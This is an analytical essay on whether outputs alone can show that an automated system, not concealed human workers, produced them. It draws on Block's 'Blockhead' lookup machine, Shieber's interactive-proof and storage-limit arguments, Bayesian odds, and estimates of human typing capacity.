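# Can a capable automated system be inferred from its outputs if hidden people could have produced them?

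## The question and the ways people can be hidden in a machine

Claims about what artificial intelligence can do usually rest on a system's outputs, such as answers, chess moves, translations and proofs. People can produce all of these too. If a system's owners keep its workings private, an observer who wants to know how capable the machine is must first find out whether a machine did the work. This problem predates computers. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" of the late eighteenth century, had a human player inside it.

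Suppose a company offers a service through a text window. A customer types a hard question, in tax law or organic chemistry, and gets a good answer a few minutes later. The company says that no person is involved. The customer knows only the question, the answer and how long the answer took.

### Three hypotheses and three questions

The answers from behind the window may come from an *automated system*, a machine that produces them with no human contribution while it runs. They may come from a *hidden team*, people the customer cannot see who produce the answers or help to produce them. Or they may come from a *composite*, in which people and a machine produce them jointly. The last two overlap, since the people in a composite are a hidden team whenever the owner conceals them. But "hidden team" is most useful as a rival explanation when it means that people do nearly all the work.

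*The Human-or-Machine Matter* (Harel and Marron, 2023) points out that even when a customer is plainly dealing with a machine, a person may be behind its decisions, composing the text on the screen or deciding when to show it. A machine can also be behind a person, as when someone reads aloud what a machine has written. The paper mentions mixed cases, such as a self-driving vehicle that people supervise and sometimes steer remotely, but leaves most of the discussion of them to future work. For the text window, these cases are too important to set aside, because a business with a half-working machine has a strong incentive to combine it with hidden people.

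People who argue about such a service tend to confuse three questions: whether the answer is good, what produced it, and whether the producer is intelligent.

A chemist can judge the answer without knowing who wrote it. She uses *output evidence*, which is whatever an observer can learn from the finished answers, moves, texts or proofs alone. The answer's *provenance* is who or what contributed the ideas and the work. Records or measurements of how an output came about, such as timing, intermediate steps and logs, are *process evidence*, which often bears on provenance more directly than output evidence does.

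In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a proof of problem 728 on a well-known list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof-checking program Lean could verify the proof, so its correctness was not in dispute. But for a while some people believed that the system had built on a human's mathematical observation, which, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), would have meant that the result was not autonomous. Checking the proof line by line could not show whether a human had contributed to it. The mathematician Terence Tao vouched for the system's autonomy, which helped settle the matter.

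Whether a system is intelligent is a separate question from whether it is automated. A pocket calculator runs without human help but nobody considers it intelligent, and a hidden team of chemists would be intelligent without being a machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems from 0, an ordinary computational tool, to 5, a system that finds and pursues its own scientific problems. The grades describe how much people intervene and, as the paper cautions, do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) likewise propose one scale for the significance of a result and another for how much of it AI contributed. Aletheia, their mathematics agent at Google DeepMind, shows why separate scales are useful. It solved several supposedly open Erdős problems on its own, but most of the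 solutions turned out to be quite elementary.

### What people can contribute

The owner's statement that no person is involved can be false, or it can be true but much less interesting than it sounds. Each can happen in more than one way.

The crudest way to hide a person in a machine is to have someone read each question and type the reply. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020), a study of the online workers behind French AI products, calls this "AI impersonation". One of its examples is Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an email assistant for scheduling meetings. For eight months, its founders answered every request by hand in place of an algorithm they had not yet written. An owner who does this and denies it is clearly lying.

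*Selective intervention*, in which people help only with the cases the machine cannot handle, is harder to catch. Tubaro and colleagues report that, as of May 2019, people made up to 25% of the calls for Google Duplex, an assistant that telephones restaurants to book tables. Once Julie Desk had its algorithm, the company put the machine's share of correct work at 80%, and its operators corrected the other 20%. A customer who tries such a service only on easy questions will get answers from the machine alone, while one who tries it on everything will see a nearly perfect record and credit it to a machine that, in Julie Desk's case, fails one time in five. The machine may do most of the work, but the claim that the service is automated is still false, and the interventions hide the failures from which an observer could have learned the machine's limits.

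*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, distinguishes three kinds of system by how much they rely on people. A "human-in-the-loop" system cannot complete any task unless a person operates or confirms it. A "human-on-the-loop" system can work more or less on its own under normal conditions. A "human-out-of-the-loop" system works on its own under all conditions, including errors and unexpected events. Under normal conditions, nobody could distinguish the last two by their outputs. Julie Desk was a "human-in-the-loop" system despite its 80%, because an operator approved every reply before it went out.

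People can also have the machine make many attempts and then pick the best one. If a machine answers a certain kind of question correctly once in twenty tries, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An expert who can recognise the right answer can therefore raise the apparent success rate from 5% to about 92% without writing any of the output.

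There is disagreement about whether a system's work still counts as automated if an expert chooses among its attempts. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research-level questions meant to show what AI could do without an expert's help. Under their rules, the AI should not rely on human input "for any mathematical idea or content". In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) saw nothing in the rules that seemed to forbid an expert to choose among attempts, but they thought this gave "a potentially huge performance advantage" that had little to do with the AI's own capability. Their own results show a small version of the effect. They ran Aletheia on two underlying models, and by the majority view of the experts they consulted, one version solved four of the ten problems and the other five. Taking the better solution to each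 problem gave six, and the team acknowledged that it drew on its own expertise to choose the solutions it preferred.

The same paper describes a separate effort as "not strictly autonomous" because two people had sampled a model's outputs and combined the best ones. Combining the best outputs is hard to distinguish sharply from picking a single winner. On a hard question, knowing which of fifty answers is right may be most of the work, so an owner who relies on selection should at least disclose the number of attempts and who chose among them.

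Requests for clarification raise a similar difficulty. A reader might ask the machine to spell out a doubtful step and get a better proof. Feng and colleagues think the result could still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the human input contained no mathematical ideas. But they add that at this level only an expert would know which step to ask about. They avoided the problem in their own run by not talking to the model after giving it the questions.

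With stored answers, people write replies to the questions they expect before the customer arrives, and the machine looks them up. Nobody contributes while it runs, so the service is an automated system and the owner's statement is literally true. But the customer can't infer from the replies that the machine can work out answers to hard questions. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered this trick when he imagined a sonnet-writing machine that merely contained a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He proposed an oral examination, with questions such as why the poem has "a summer's day" and whether "a winter's day" would do. The philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, which would pass even that examination. In practice, follow-up questions are good at exposing a recording, but they don't expose a live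 person, who can answer them as well as anyone. An examiner who relies on them has therefore ruled out only one kind of hidden help.

Last, people contribute the work that a machine learns from in training. Workers record sentences, label photographs and outline tomatoes in pictures of salads, which Tubaro and colleagues class as "AI preparation". The people who wrote the texts a language model learns from have contributed too. If this work counted against automation, no machine that learns from people could be automated. By the same standard, few people could call their work their own. Turing asked who could be sure that his original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

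The current dispute about training is over originality. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes an AI screening of 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Human experts evaluated the results and classed 13 problems as addressed, but solutions to eight of these were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues, whose system Aletheia did the screening, also report that one problem it solved, number 397, was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. They dropped it from their classification. A machine can therefore return an idea that a person had first, even if nobody helped it during the run.

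### Weighing the hypotheses

An observer at the text window can seldom rule any of the three hypotheses out, so what matters is how far each piece of evidence should move her. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its odds form is the convenient one here. Write A for the automated system, T for the hidden team and E for the evidence, and leave the composite aside for a moment. Then:

P(A | E) / P(T | E) = [P(A) / P(T)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | T)]

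The left side is the odds of A relative to T after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which are the same odds before seeing the evidence. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if T is.

Suppose the customer considers only two hypotheses, automation and hidden people, and starts at odds of 1 to 4 for automation, a probability of 20%. She asks about a point of tax law and gets a correct, well-written reply. If a team of tax lawyers was just as likely as a capable machine to produce such a reply, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 1 to 4, however good the reply is. Ten more like it wouldn't change the odds either, so long as the team could have written them equally well. Now suppose she sends a thousand different questions at once and gets a thousand good replies within a minute.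 If she judges this 20 times more probable from a machine than from a team, the odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

The ratio can also fall below 1. If a witty and tactful reply is twice as probable from people as from a machine, it lowers her odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, so an owner can hurt his own case by showing the service's best work. This fits a general point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A brilliant answer does not undermine the hypothesis of a hidden team if the team could easily have written it.

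Observers with different priors can agree about a likelihood ratio and still reach very different conclusions. On the same thousand replies, someone who trusts the owner and starts at even odds will reach 20 to 1, while a sceptic who starts at 1 to 100 will reach only 1 to 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) observes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can know the likelihoods, which confines any remaining disagreement to the priors. Observers reading replies in a text window can disagree about the likelihoods too, because the probability that a hidden team could produce a thousand quick replies depends on whether they imagine three clerks or three hundred specialists with prepared notes.

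We can now add the composite back, because the rule gives the right relative odds for any set of hypotheses, however much probability the others have, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. The customer's prior odds might be 1 to 4 to 5 for automated system, hidden team and composite. A hidden team is 20 times less likely than an automated system to produce the thousand quick replies, but a composite in which people handle only the rare hard case is just as likely to produce them as a fully automated system. The new odds are 1 to 0.2 to 5. Automation is now five times as probable as the hidden team, as before, but its probability is only about 16%, against about 81% for the composite. Evidence that no team could have done the work alone is therefore weak evidence that no person took part.

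### How the Turing test differs

The best-known test of machines by their outputs is the imitation game, which Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with two players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now have in mind, the players are a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the interrogator often picks wrongly. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

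Shieber (2004) compares the Turing test to checking whether something is a metre long by putting it beside an object already accepted as a metre long and looking for a difference. This measurement works because whoever arranges it knows which object is which. The interrogator does not know which player is the machine but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses, he does know that one of them is. The rules also keep people out of the machine, since Turing wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner" and admitted only digital computers.

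*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the test by 2029. Under these rules, the computer "may not include a biological Human", and a committee of three must devise procedures to deter cheating and verify the integrity of the session.

Only the company that owns the text window knows what is behind it, and the company profits if customers believe it is a machine. Passing the Turing test would be no evidence of automation here, because a hidden person would pass it easily. Harel and Marron therefore treat Turing's game as a special case of the everyday question, one set in a controlled laboratory.

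Hidden people also reverse the pretence in Turing's game, since they have to pass for a machine, while his machine has to pass for a person. Turing briefly considered this reversal as a complaint about the game's fairness. He thought a man pretending to be the machine "would clearly make a very poor showing", because slowness and mistakes in arithmetic would give him away at once. They would not give away a man using a computer, but he would already be part of a composite of person and machine.

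## The case that outputs cannot show where an ability comes from

A person with a computer can answer for a machine as the questions come in, but people can also work out the answers beforehand. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a simple device that plays back answers prepared this way. His example, nicknamed "Blockhead", is the usual starting point for the view that no performance can show that an ability belongs to the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often call it a knockdown objection to the Turing test. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects the argument but concedes that almost everyone who hears it agrees with its conclusion.

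### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is nothing more than being able to behave in certain ways. He considers the best version he could construct, on which a thing has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type to it. To refute this, he needed a machine that had this capacity but no intelligence.

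He began with the fact that people type at a limited speed on a limited number of keys, so the number of different conversations that fit into an hour is finite, though enormous. Most of them are gibberish. A very large and clever team goes through them and keeps every conversation in which the second speaker makes sense, by a relaxed standard that allows nonsense if the first speaker asks for it. The team records these conversations on tape and does nothing after that.

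An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine then searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. The machine always finds a match because the team has covered everything the interrogator could type, including insults and random letters.

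Block also described a smaller version, in which the team writes just one reply to each possible remark, then one reply to each possible answer to that, and so on down a branching tree. The writers may find this easier if they imagine a particular person, such as an aunt whose nephew has brought her in to answer silly questions. Block's later chapter *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* gives some sample replies. Asked to explain general relativity, the aunt says "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the interrogator types a string of x's and y's, she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

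Such a machine would pass any hour-long Turing test. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." In the later chapter, he replaces the toaster with a jukebox, which is a better comparison because a jukebox also plays on request what people recorded earlier. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, finds the basic idea earlier, in a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy that one could in principle design a machine with a ready-made reply to anything it might be asked.

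The verdict mixes two thoughts, that people composed every reply and that the machine only matches strings. Block separates them in a footnote. If the same tape had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no team behind it, he thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. McDermott also leaves out the team, but he supposes that a program that accurately models a human mind generated the whole table automatically. He argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program, since the table is only an "optimized" form of it.

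They disagree about whether the machine thinks. But someone who wants to know whether people were involved could not tell from the replies, because a team, a program or an accident could each have produced a tape with the same conversations.

### The radio and the chess relay

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, since both relay someone else's intelligence. If an intelligent person is at the other end, sensible replies to whatever one says come out of the radio, but nobody credits the radio with intelligence.

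The team that wrote the list receives nothing from the interrogator and influences the replies only through what it stored beforehand, whereas the person on the radio has to hear each question to answer it. Block therefore allows that the list machine has a capacity to reply sensibly, while the radio has none of its own. He applies the same standard to an odder case, in which tiny creatures inside the machine keep lengthening the tapes during the conversation. He thinks the machine is still the one responding as long as the creatures never learn what the interrogator has said. He contrasts this with the "machine" of long ago whose hidden occupant listened to the questions and produced the answers.

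The list machine is thus an automated system, since nobody has to contribute while it runs, and the radio conceals a team. For a company that wants to fake a capable machine, the radio is far more practical. It needs no storage, and its team has to think of replies only to the questions customers ask. The team can also discuss this morning's news. Block admits the list machine couldn't do this unless the programmers kept rewriting the list, and he suggests they could instead play a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

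McDermott doubts that there is any difference in kind between replies a hidden person types live and replies people wrote in advance. He starts with an actor who types the aunt's replies live, which everyone would regard as cheating. Next he imagines enough actors, about 10^367 by his estimate, to prepare a reply to every remark the interrogator could make next, and a machine plays back the one that fits. Then the actors work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually a whole hour ahead, by which point they have written Block's list. Each step only lengthens the delay between the actors and the interrogator, and McDermott sees no point at which a delayed message from people becomes the machine's own reply. He quotes Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that an interrogator facing stored answers is really asking which of two sets of human answers came through a computer.

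McDermott seems to be right about who did the thinking. But preparing replies in advance is much harder than giving them live. Each additional remark the actors work ahead multiplies the number of replies they must prepare by 10^367, while a live actor needs only one reply per question. An observer who suspects hidden people therefore has much more reason to suspect that someone is answering by radio than that the answers come from a prepared list.

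In Block's other comparison, the people who supply the ability do not know they are doing so. Jones plays brilliantly against two of the world's foremost grandmasters at the same time. He moves second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and continues this way until the games end. He read about the method in a comic book. The games are no evidence that Jones is intelligent, let alone good at chess. Block adds that, according to the philosopher Georges Rey, the story is true.

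The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose one. For an unknown amateur, that would be a remarkable result. Someone who saw only one of the games would have good reason to think him very strong, but someone who compared the two records would see that they were identical, move for move, and would probably work out the trick. This deception therefore depends on the observer seeing only some of the outputs. Jones could avoid that risk by getting his moves over a radio from a grandmaster who was playing nobody else.

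Shieber acknowledges that the Turing test can be beaten in the same way. A machine that could not pass on its own could act as the judge in a second test. It would put its interrogator's questions to the human player there and send back the answers. Similarly, the company behind the text window could forward each tax question to a rival firm's helpline, whose staff would unknowingly serve as a hidden team.

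### Sifting random text

People can also supply the ability without composing anything. An expert who picks the best of a machine's attempts supplies some of it, and people who doubt that AI makes discoveries by itself have argued that human selection could supply all of it.

Imagine a program that types characters at random. Trillions of people each run it a million times a second and publish only the rare output that is a valid proof of an important theorem. Given enough time, the program will have "discovered" a great deal of mathematics. It typed every character of the published proofs, but it has no mathematical ability, because all of the ability came from the people who selected them. A language model needs far fewer tries because it is much more likely to produce something worth keeping, but doubters claim that the credit still belongs mainly to the person who decides what the model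 should work on and which results to keep.

How well the comparison applies depends on how much the sifters have to reject. A keyboard with 64 symbols can produce 64^1000, or 2^6000, different strings of 1,000 characters. Picking out one particular proof of that length therefore takes 6,000 bits of information, as much as writing it down would. Picking one of a model's fifty attempts takes at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. When the team behind Aletheia chose between two versions' solutions to the First Proof problems, the choice supplied at most one bit per problem.

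Bits are a crude measure of intellectual work, since recognising the one correct proof among fifty may take an expert a week. But counting them does show that a random typist is a poor model of a system that is right one time in twenty. Some of the sifting could also be done without people, since a proof checker such as Lean can reject invalid proofs. A random typist joined to a checker would be an automated system, though far too slow to be useful. People would be harder to replace in deciding which of the valid theorems were important, because nearly all of them would be trivial.

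Still, regardless of these numbers, someone who reads only the published proof cannot tell whether it was the program's first attempt or the only success sifted from 2^6000 attempts.

### The argument in premises

The examples support a general argument:

1. For any finite set of outputs that an automated system could produce, there is a possible arrangement in which people supply the ability and the outputs are the same.
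2. An observer who has only output evidence would see exactly the same thing in both cases.
3. Evidence that would be exactly the same in both cases cannot prove which of them is the real one.
4. So output evidence alone cannot prove that the ability belongs to the machine.

The argument is valid. The second premise is true by definition, since output evidence excludes timing and every other trace of how the outputs were produced. Including timing would not expose Block's machine either. McDermott notes that the list would have to store a delay with each reply so that the machine paused in the right places, because a simulated aunt who took as long to add 347 and 702 as to divide 40803 by 203 would arouse suspicion.

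Premise 1 is true only if "possible" is used in a very broad sense. If a machine's outputs exceed what any actual group of experts could produce, the hidden people must be more numerous than any actual group, have more time, or be extraordinarily lucky. Block was justified in using this broad sense because of what he was trying to prove, but someone who wants to know what is behind a particular text window may not be.

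### What intelligence is and what an observer may infer

Block's own conclusion is about what intelligence is. He argues for *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He is attacking a proposed definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, so a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. If that definition were right, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be impossible in any universe, whatever its physics, just as a married bachelor is impossible if "bachelor" means an unmarried man.

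Block replies to the complaint that nobody could build his machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible. He estimates that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of these make sense, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, the list would need 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he wrote, as NedBlock (2010), that the machine is of course impossible but that this "is OK because the point is a conceptual one".

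An observer at the text window wants to know what to believe about this service from its replies, rather than to define thinking, so it matters a great deal that a list of 10^1500 conversations cannot exist. Copeland and Proudfoot, two philosophers whom McDermott quotes, argue that a machine using such a list is a problem for Turing only if he meant to define thinking, and they find no evidence that he did. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, also grants that the machine is conceivable and bases his answer on the limited storage capacity of the actual universe.

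Block accepts that outputs can be evidence of intelligence. In the later chapter he writes that "performance is evidence for competence", and that if our best thinkers about thinking judge that something thinks, it is rational for the rest of us to believe it. McDermott complains that many readers have nevertheless concluded that passing a Turing test is no evidence of intelligence at all. That claim is much stronger than Block's, and his machine example does not establish it.

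Answering one of the two questions also need not settle the other. A behaviourist who thinks Block is wrong about intelligence still has to ask whether the good answers come from the machine or from somebody in the next room. Someone who accepts Block's account of intelligence could still be confident, after watching a service for long enough, that neither a list nor a team could be behind it.

### Replies and objections

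Block attributes the list's intelligence to its programmers because people thought of each particular reply. When the list makes a clever pun, the programmers may be able to name the colleague who came up with it. One could object that this reasoning would credit every machine's intelligence to whoever built it, but Block replies that he relies on no such principle. If people build a machine that can learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents had a great deal to do with it. McDermott agrees about machines in general, and observes that a game-playing program can find a forced win that its programmer could never have seen.

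The question, then, is whether a person had already thought of this particular output. For most of a strong chess program's moves, no one had. Other cases are harder to judge, such as Aletheia's solution to the Erdős problem that closely resembled an olympiad question. Aletheia may have worked the solution out or reproduced something from its training, and the proof would read much the same either way.

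Another objection is that Block merely gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning. We ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do, so he may seem to have changed the subject by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Block replies that people who learn how Jones played stop regarding him as a genius, and they don't need a new definition to do so. Our ordinary concept already allows a performance to mislead us when it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. Block also borrows a point from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about words for natural kinds, that a thing can meet all the usual tests for being an X and still turn out not to be one, as with fool's gold, without any change in the word's meaning.

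Block doesn't think a machine has to work as we do to be intelligent, either. He imagines Martians who converse, trade and make films as people do but whose minds process information quite differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the list because its processing lacks a certain "richness". He admits he can't say much about what this richness is, but he thinks he doesn't have to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better definition to offer. This is a reasonable way to refute a definition, but it gives little help to someone who has looked inside a real system and wants to know whether its processing is rich enough.

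The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the list machine is unintelligent but denies that its inner workings are the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that its linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

The machine does behave differently from a person in some ways. It cannot reply once its hour is over, and it cannot discuss anything that happened after the team finished writing. In the version with one reply per remark, it gives the same replies whenever an interrogator types the same remarks, and McDermott says the judges must not compare notes, because the repetition might give the machine away. Block answers the point about the time limit by saying that people have limits too, since no human being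 could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. He grants that people with unlimited memory and motivation might go on forever while his machine could not, but he thinks a behaviourist can't use this difference, because describing it means separating memory and motivation from the rest of the mind.

If Ben-Yami is right, an interrogator who could test the list machine widely enough would not have to open it. This would restore a connection between behaviour and intelligence, but it would do little to show where the intelligence comes from. The replies that come over the radio are intelligent by any behavioural standard, because an intelligent person is giving them.

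The radio is therefore the example that an observer should worry about, and also the one where the argument in premises is easiest to misuse. The premises show only that a company's outputs do not prove its claims. People who doubt those claims usually want to conclude that the outputs are no reason to believe them, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that the outputs are just as probable from a hidden team as from a machine. That may be about right for one good answer to one question in tax law, when there is no hurry. But a live team has to read each question, think about it and type a reply, and a company could hire and keep quiet only so many experts. As the questions become more numerous and varied, it remains possible that a team answered them all, but it becomes less and less probable.

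## The case that human limits can make outputs sufficient

An observer can sometimes calculate how improbable a hidden explanation is. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, did this for Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible conversation. He argues that a Turing test can expose the machine if we accept a proof with a tiny, known chance of error and assume that the machine must fit in our universe. His calculation does not apply to people who answer live, but their limits support a similar argument with more loopholes.

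### Proof by questioning

Shieber borrows his notion of proof from computer science, where Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced it in 1985. In an *interactive proof*, a questioner puts random challenges to someone who claims to know something or be able to do something. Each correct response makes the questioner more confident. She never reaches certainty, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by asking more questions.

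His example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if someone could pair up their points so that the lines match. With thousands of points, this can be extremely hard to check. Suppose Peter claims that two graphs differ in structure, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its points and sends him the result. He must say which graph she started with. If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them and he can work out which. If they have the same structure, the copy matches both and he can only guess. If she repeats the test twenty times, his chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

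Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, had already modelled the Turing test as an interactive proof. They concluded that an interrogator could tell people from machines with arbitrarily high probability, provided that human intelligence includes all machine intelligence and that no machine with bounded resources can simulate human intelligence. Shieber finds it unclear what their analysis shows because these assumptions are so strong.

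He uses interactive proof more modestly, to get from a sample of conversations to a general ability. If three out of four darts thrown at random at a board land on red, most of the board is probably red, and this is much safer to conclude after a hundred throws than after four. We can say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge holds k randomly chosen conversations and passes the machine if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity will pass is then less than e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. A random typist might get through one conversation by luck, but not dozens. Other thresholds would change how many conversations the judge needs, but her chance of error would still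 fall exponentially as she held more of them.

This proof convinces only the person who asked the questions. If a company publishes a thousand impressive transcripts, a reader cannot know whether the company agreed on the questions in advance or kept to a topic that its machine handles well. Shieber calls this the "cooked demo" and thinks the only sure way to avoid it is to ask the questions oneself. A customer at the text window should therefore trust the answers to her own questions more than the examples on the company's website.

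### How long a stored list could last

Block's machine would pass the judge's test because it has a sensible reply to everything. Shieber argues that no such machine could exist. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of conversations the list must cover by 2^5, or 32. At a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, the number grows about 100,000-fold every second.

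In the 2007 paper, he compares this growth with a generous estimate of all the storage in the universe. He supposes that one bit could fit into a cube 10^-35 metres across, roughly the scale below which physicists think storing anything would create a black hole. A cubic metre would then hold 10^105 bits. The part of the universe that could affect us is at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold 10^184 bits, which he raises to 10^200 to be safe. A list of all conversations n bits long needs at least 2^n bits of storage, so n is at most log₂(10^200), which he puts at about 670. That is around 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. In a longer test, the list would lack replies to some questions, and the judge would need to find only one of them.

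The estimate is robust. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more, the list would run out after about 800 words, in less than five minutes. If the company left half of the possible conversations off the list, that would extend the conversations it could cover by only one bit, or about one character.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit by considering how long the machine would take to fetch a reply. With newer figures for the age of the universe, the original method gives 36.6 seconds. But a signal from storage more than 36.6 light-seconds away could not arrive before the test was over, so that storage is useless. The storage that remains would last for only 27.2 seconds, which rules out a little more of it, and the calculation soon settles at 27.1 seconds. The size and age of the universe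 no longer matter, because only storage within about 8 million kilometres can help. His calculations for other machines give these limits:

| Machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| Storage as large as the universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| Largest useful storage, allowing for signal time | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, if surface area limits storage, as work on quantum gravity suggests | about 18 seconds |
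| Storage the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| Storage one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| Storage one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The surface-area figure and the 5.6-second figure are based on a lower estimate of how much storage fits into a given space. The other rows use the estimate of one bit per tiny cube. Shieber concludes that a test this short would hardly be a Turing test.

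The argument depends on the judge being free to ask about anything. A help desk that accepts only questions about parking permits could answer from a stored list for years. The argument also depends on the machine only looking up stored replies. A program that assembled replies from reusable parts could need far less storage, but it would not be the simple list that Block described. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, and he leaves open whether some other argument shows that a machine could pass without being intelligent.

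### Why a live team escapes

The person at the other end of Block's radio doesn't need this storage, so she can keep talking for as long as she stays awake. After a thousand good conversations through the text window, a customer has excellent evidence that something behind it can converse, but still doesn't know whether it is a machine.

Shieber points out that cryptographers have met the same problem. In 1987, Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio described a "mafia fraud" against a method of proving identity in which a person answers random challenges to show that he knows a secret key without revealing it. An impostor without the key can open a second session with the real owner, pass on each challenge and send back the owner's answers, much as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves. The questioner then receives correct answers but is mistaken about who produced them.

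To rule out a team, a customer needs outputs that people could not have produced. Bradford and Wollowski assumed that people can do whatever machines can, but they noted an exception for the speed and accuracy of arithmetic. The case against a hidden team rests on exceptions of this kind:

1. People working without a machine's help could produce outputs like these only up to some limit.
2. The outputs exceed that limit.
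3. So people almost certainly did not produce them all without a machine's help.

This argument depends much more on good estimates than Shieber's does. The storage his machine needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so even an enormous error in the estimated size of the universe barely changes how long the conversation must be. The size of a team grows only in proportion to the work, so if the customer overestimates the work tenfold, she overestimates the team tenfold too.

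### What people working alone cannot do

Speed is the easiest limit to check. Timing is evidence about the process, but a customer can measure it with a clock. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* reports that most people in a study of 168,000 typed 30 to 60 words a minute, and some typed more than 120. *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference by 赛博禅心 (2026), reports that the fastest tier of the company's GPT-6 Astra model produces 300 tokens a second. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write. By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 13,500 words a minute, more than a hundred times as fast as a very good typist.

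Nobody can type as fast as the text appears, but somebody may have typed it earlier. The customer should therefore ask about something nobody could have foreseen. She might paste in a new 50,000-word contract and ask which of its clauses conflict. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than three hours to read it. A hundred people could read 500 words each in two minutes, but probably none of them would see both conflicting clauses. The company's best defence is to promise answers only "within a day", since she then cannot test its speed.

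She can test the size of the team by opening many conversations at once. If 500 sessions each get a new, difficult chemistry question at the same time and all give good answers within a minute, a team would need hundreds of chemists on duty, or fewer if each could handle several chats. The company could limit how many sessions a customer may open or put her in a queue, and neither would necessarily be suspicious, because machines have limited capacity too. Several customers acting together could get around a limit on each account, but not a queue.

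For a very large service, total volume is the strongest limit. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Suppose that each user gets only one reply a week and that it is 200 words long. Suppose also that a typist types 40 words a minute for 40 hours a week, without stopping to read a question or think about it. Then:

- Replies: 1.2 billion × 200 = 240 billion words a week
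- One typist: 40 × 60 × 40 = 96,000 words a week
- Team: 240 billion ÷ 96,000 = 2.5 million full-time typists

Only the number of users comes from OpenAI. The typing speed is ordinary by Aalto's figures, and the other numbers are assumptions, most of which favour the team. If everyone typed 120 words a minute, the company would still need about 830,000 typists. One reply per user is also probably too low. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that its APIs, which let other software use its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 150 trillion a week. Much of this is input, but if only one token in a hundred were output, that would still be over a trillion words a week, more than four times the total in the calculation.

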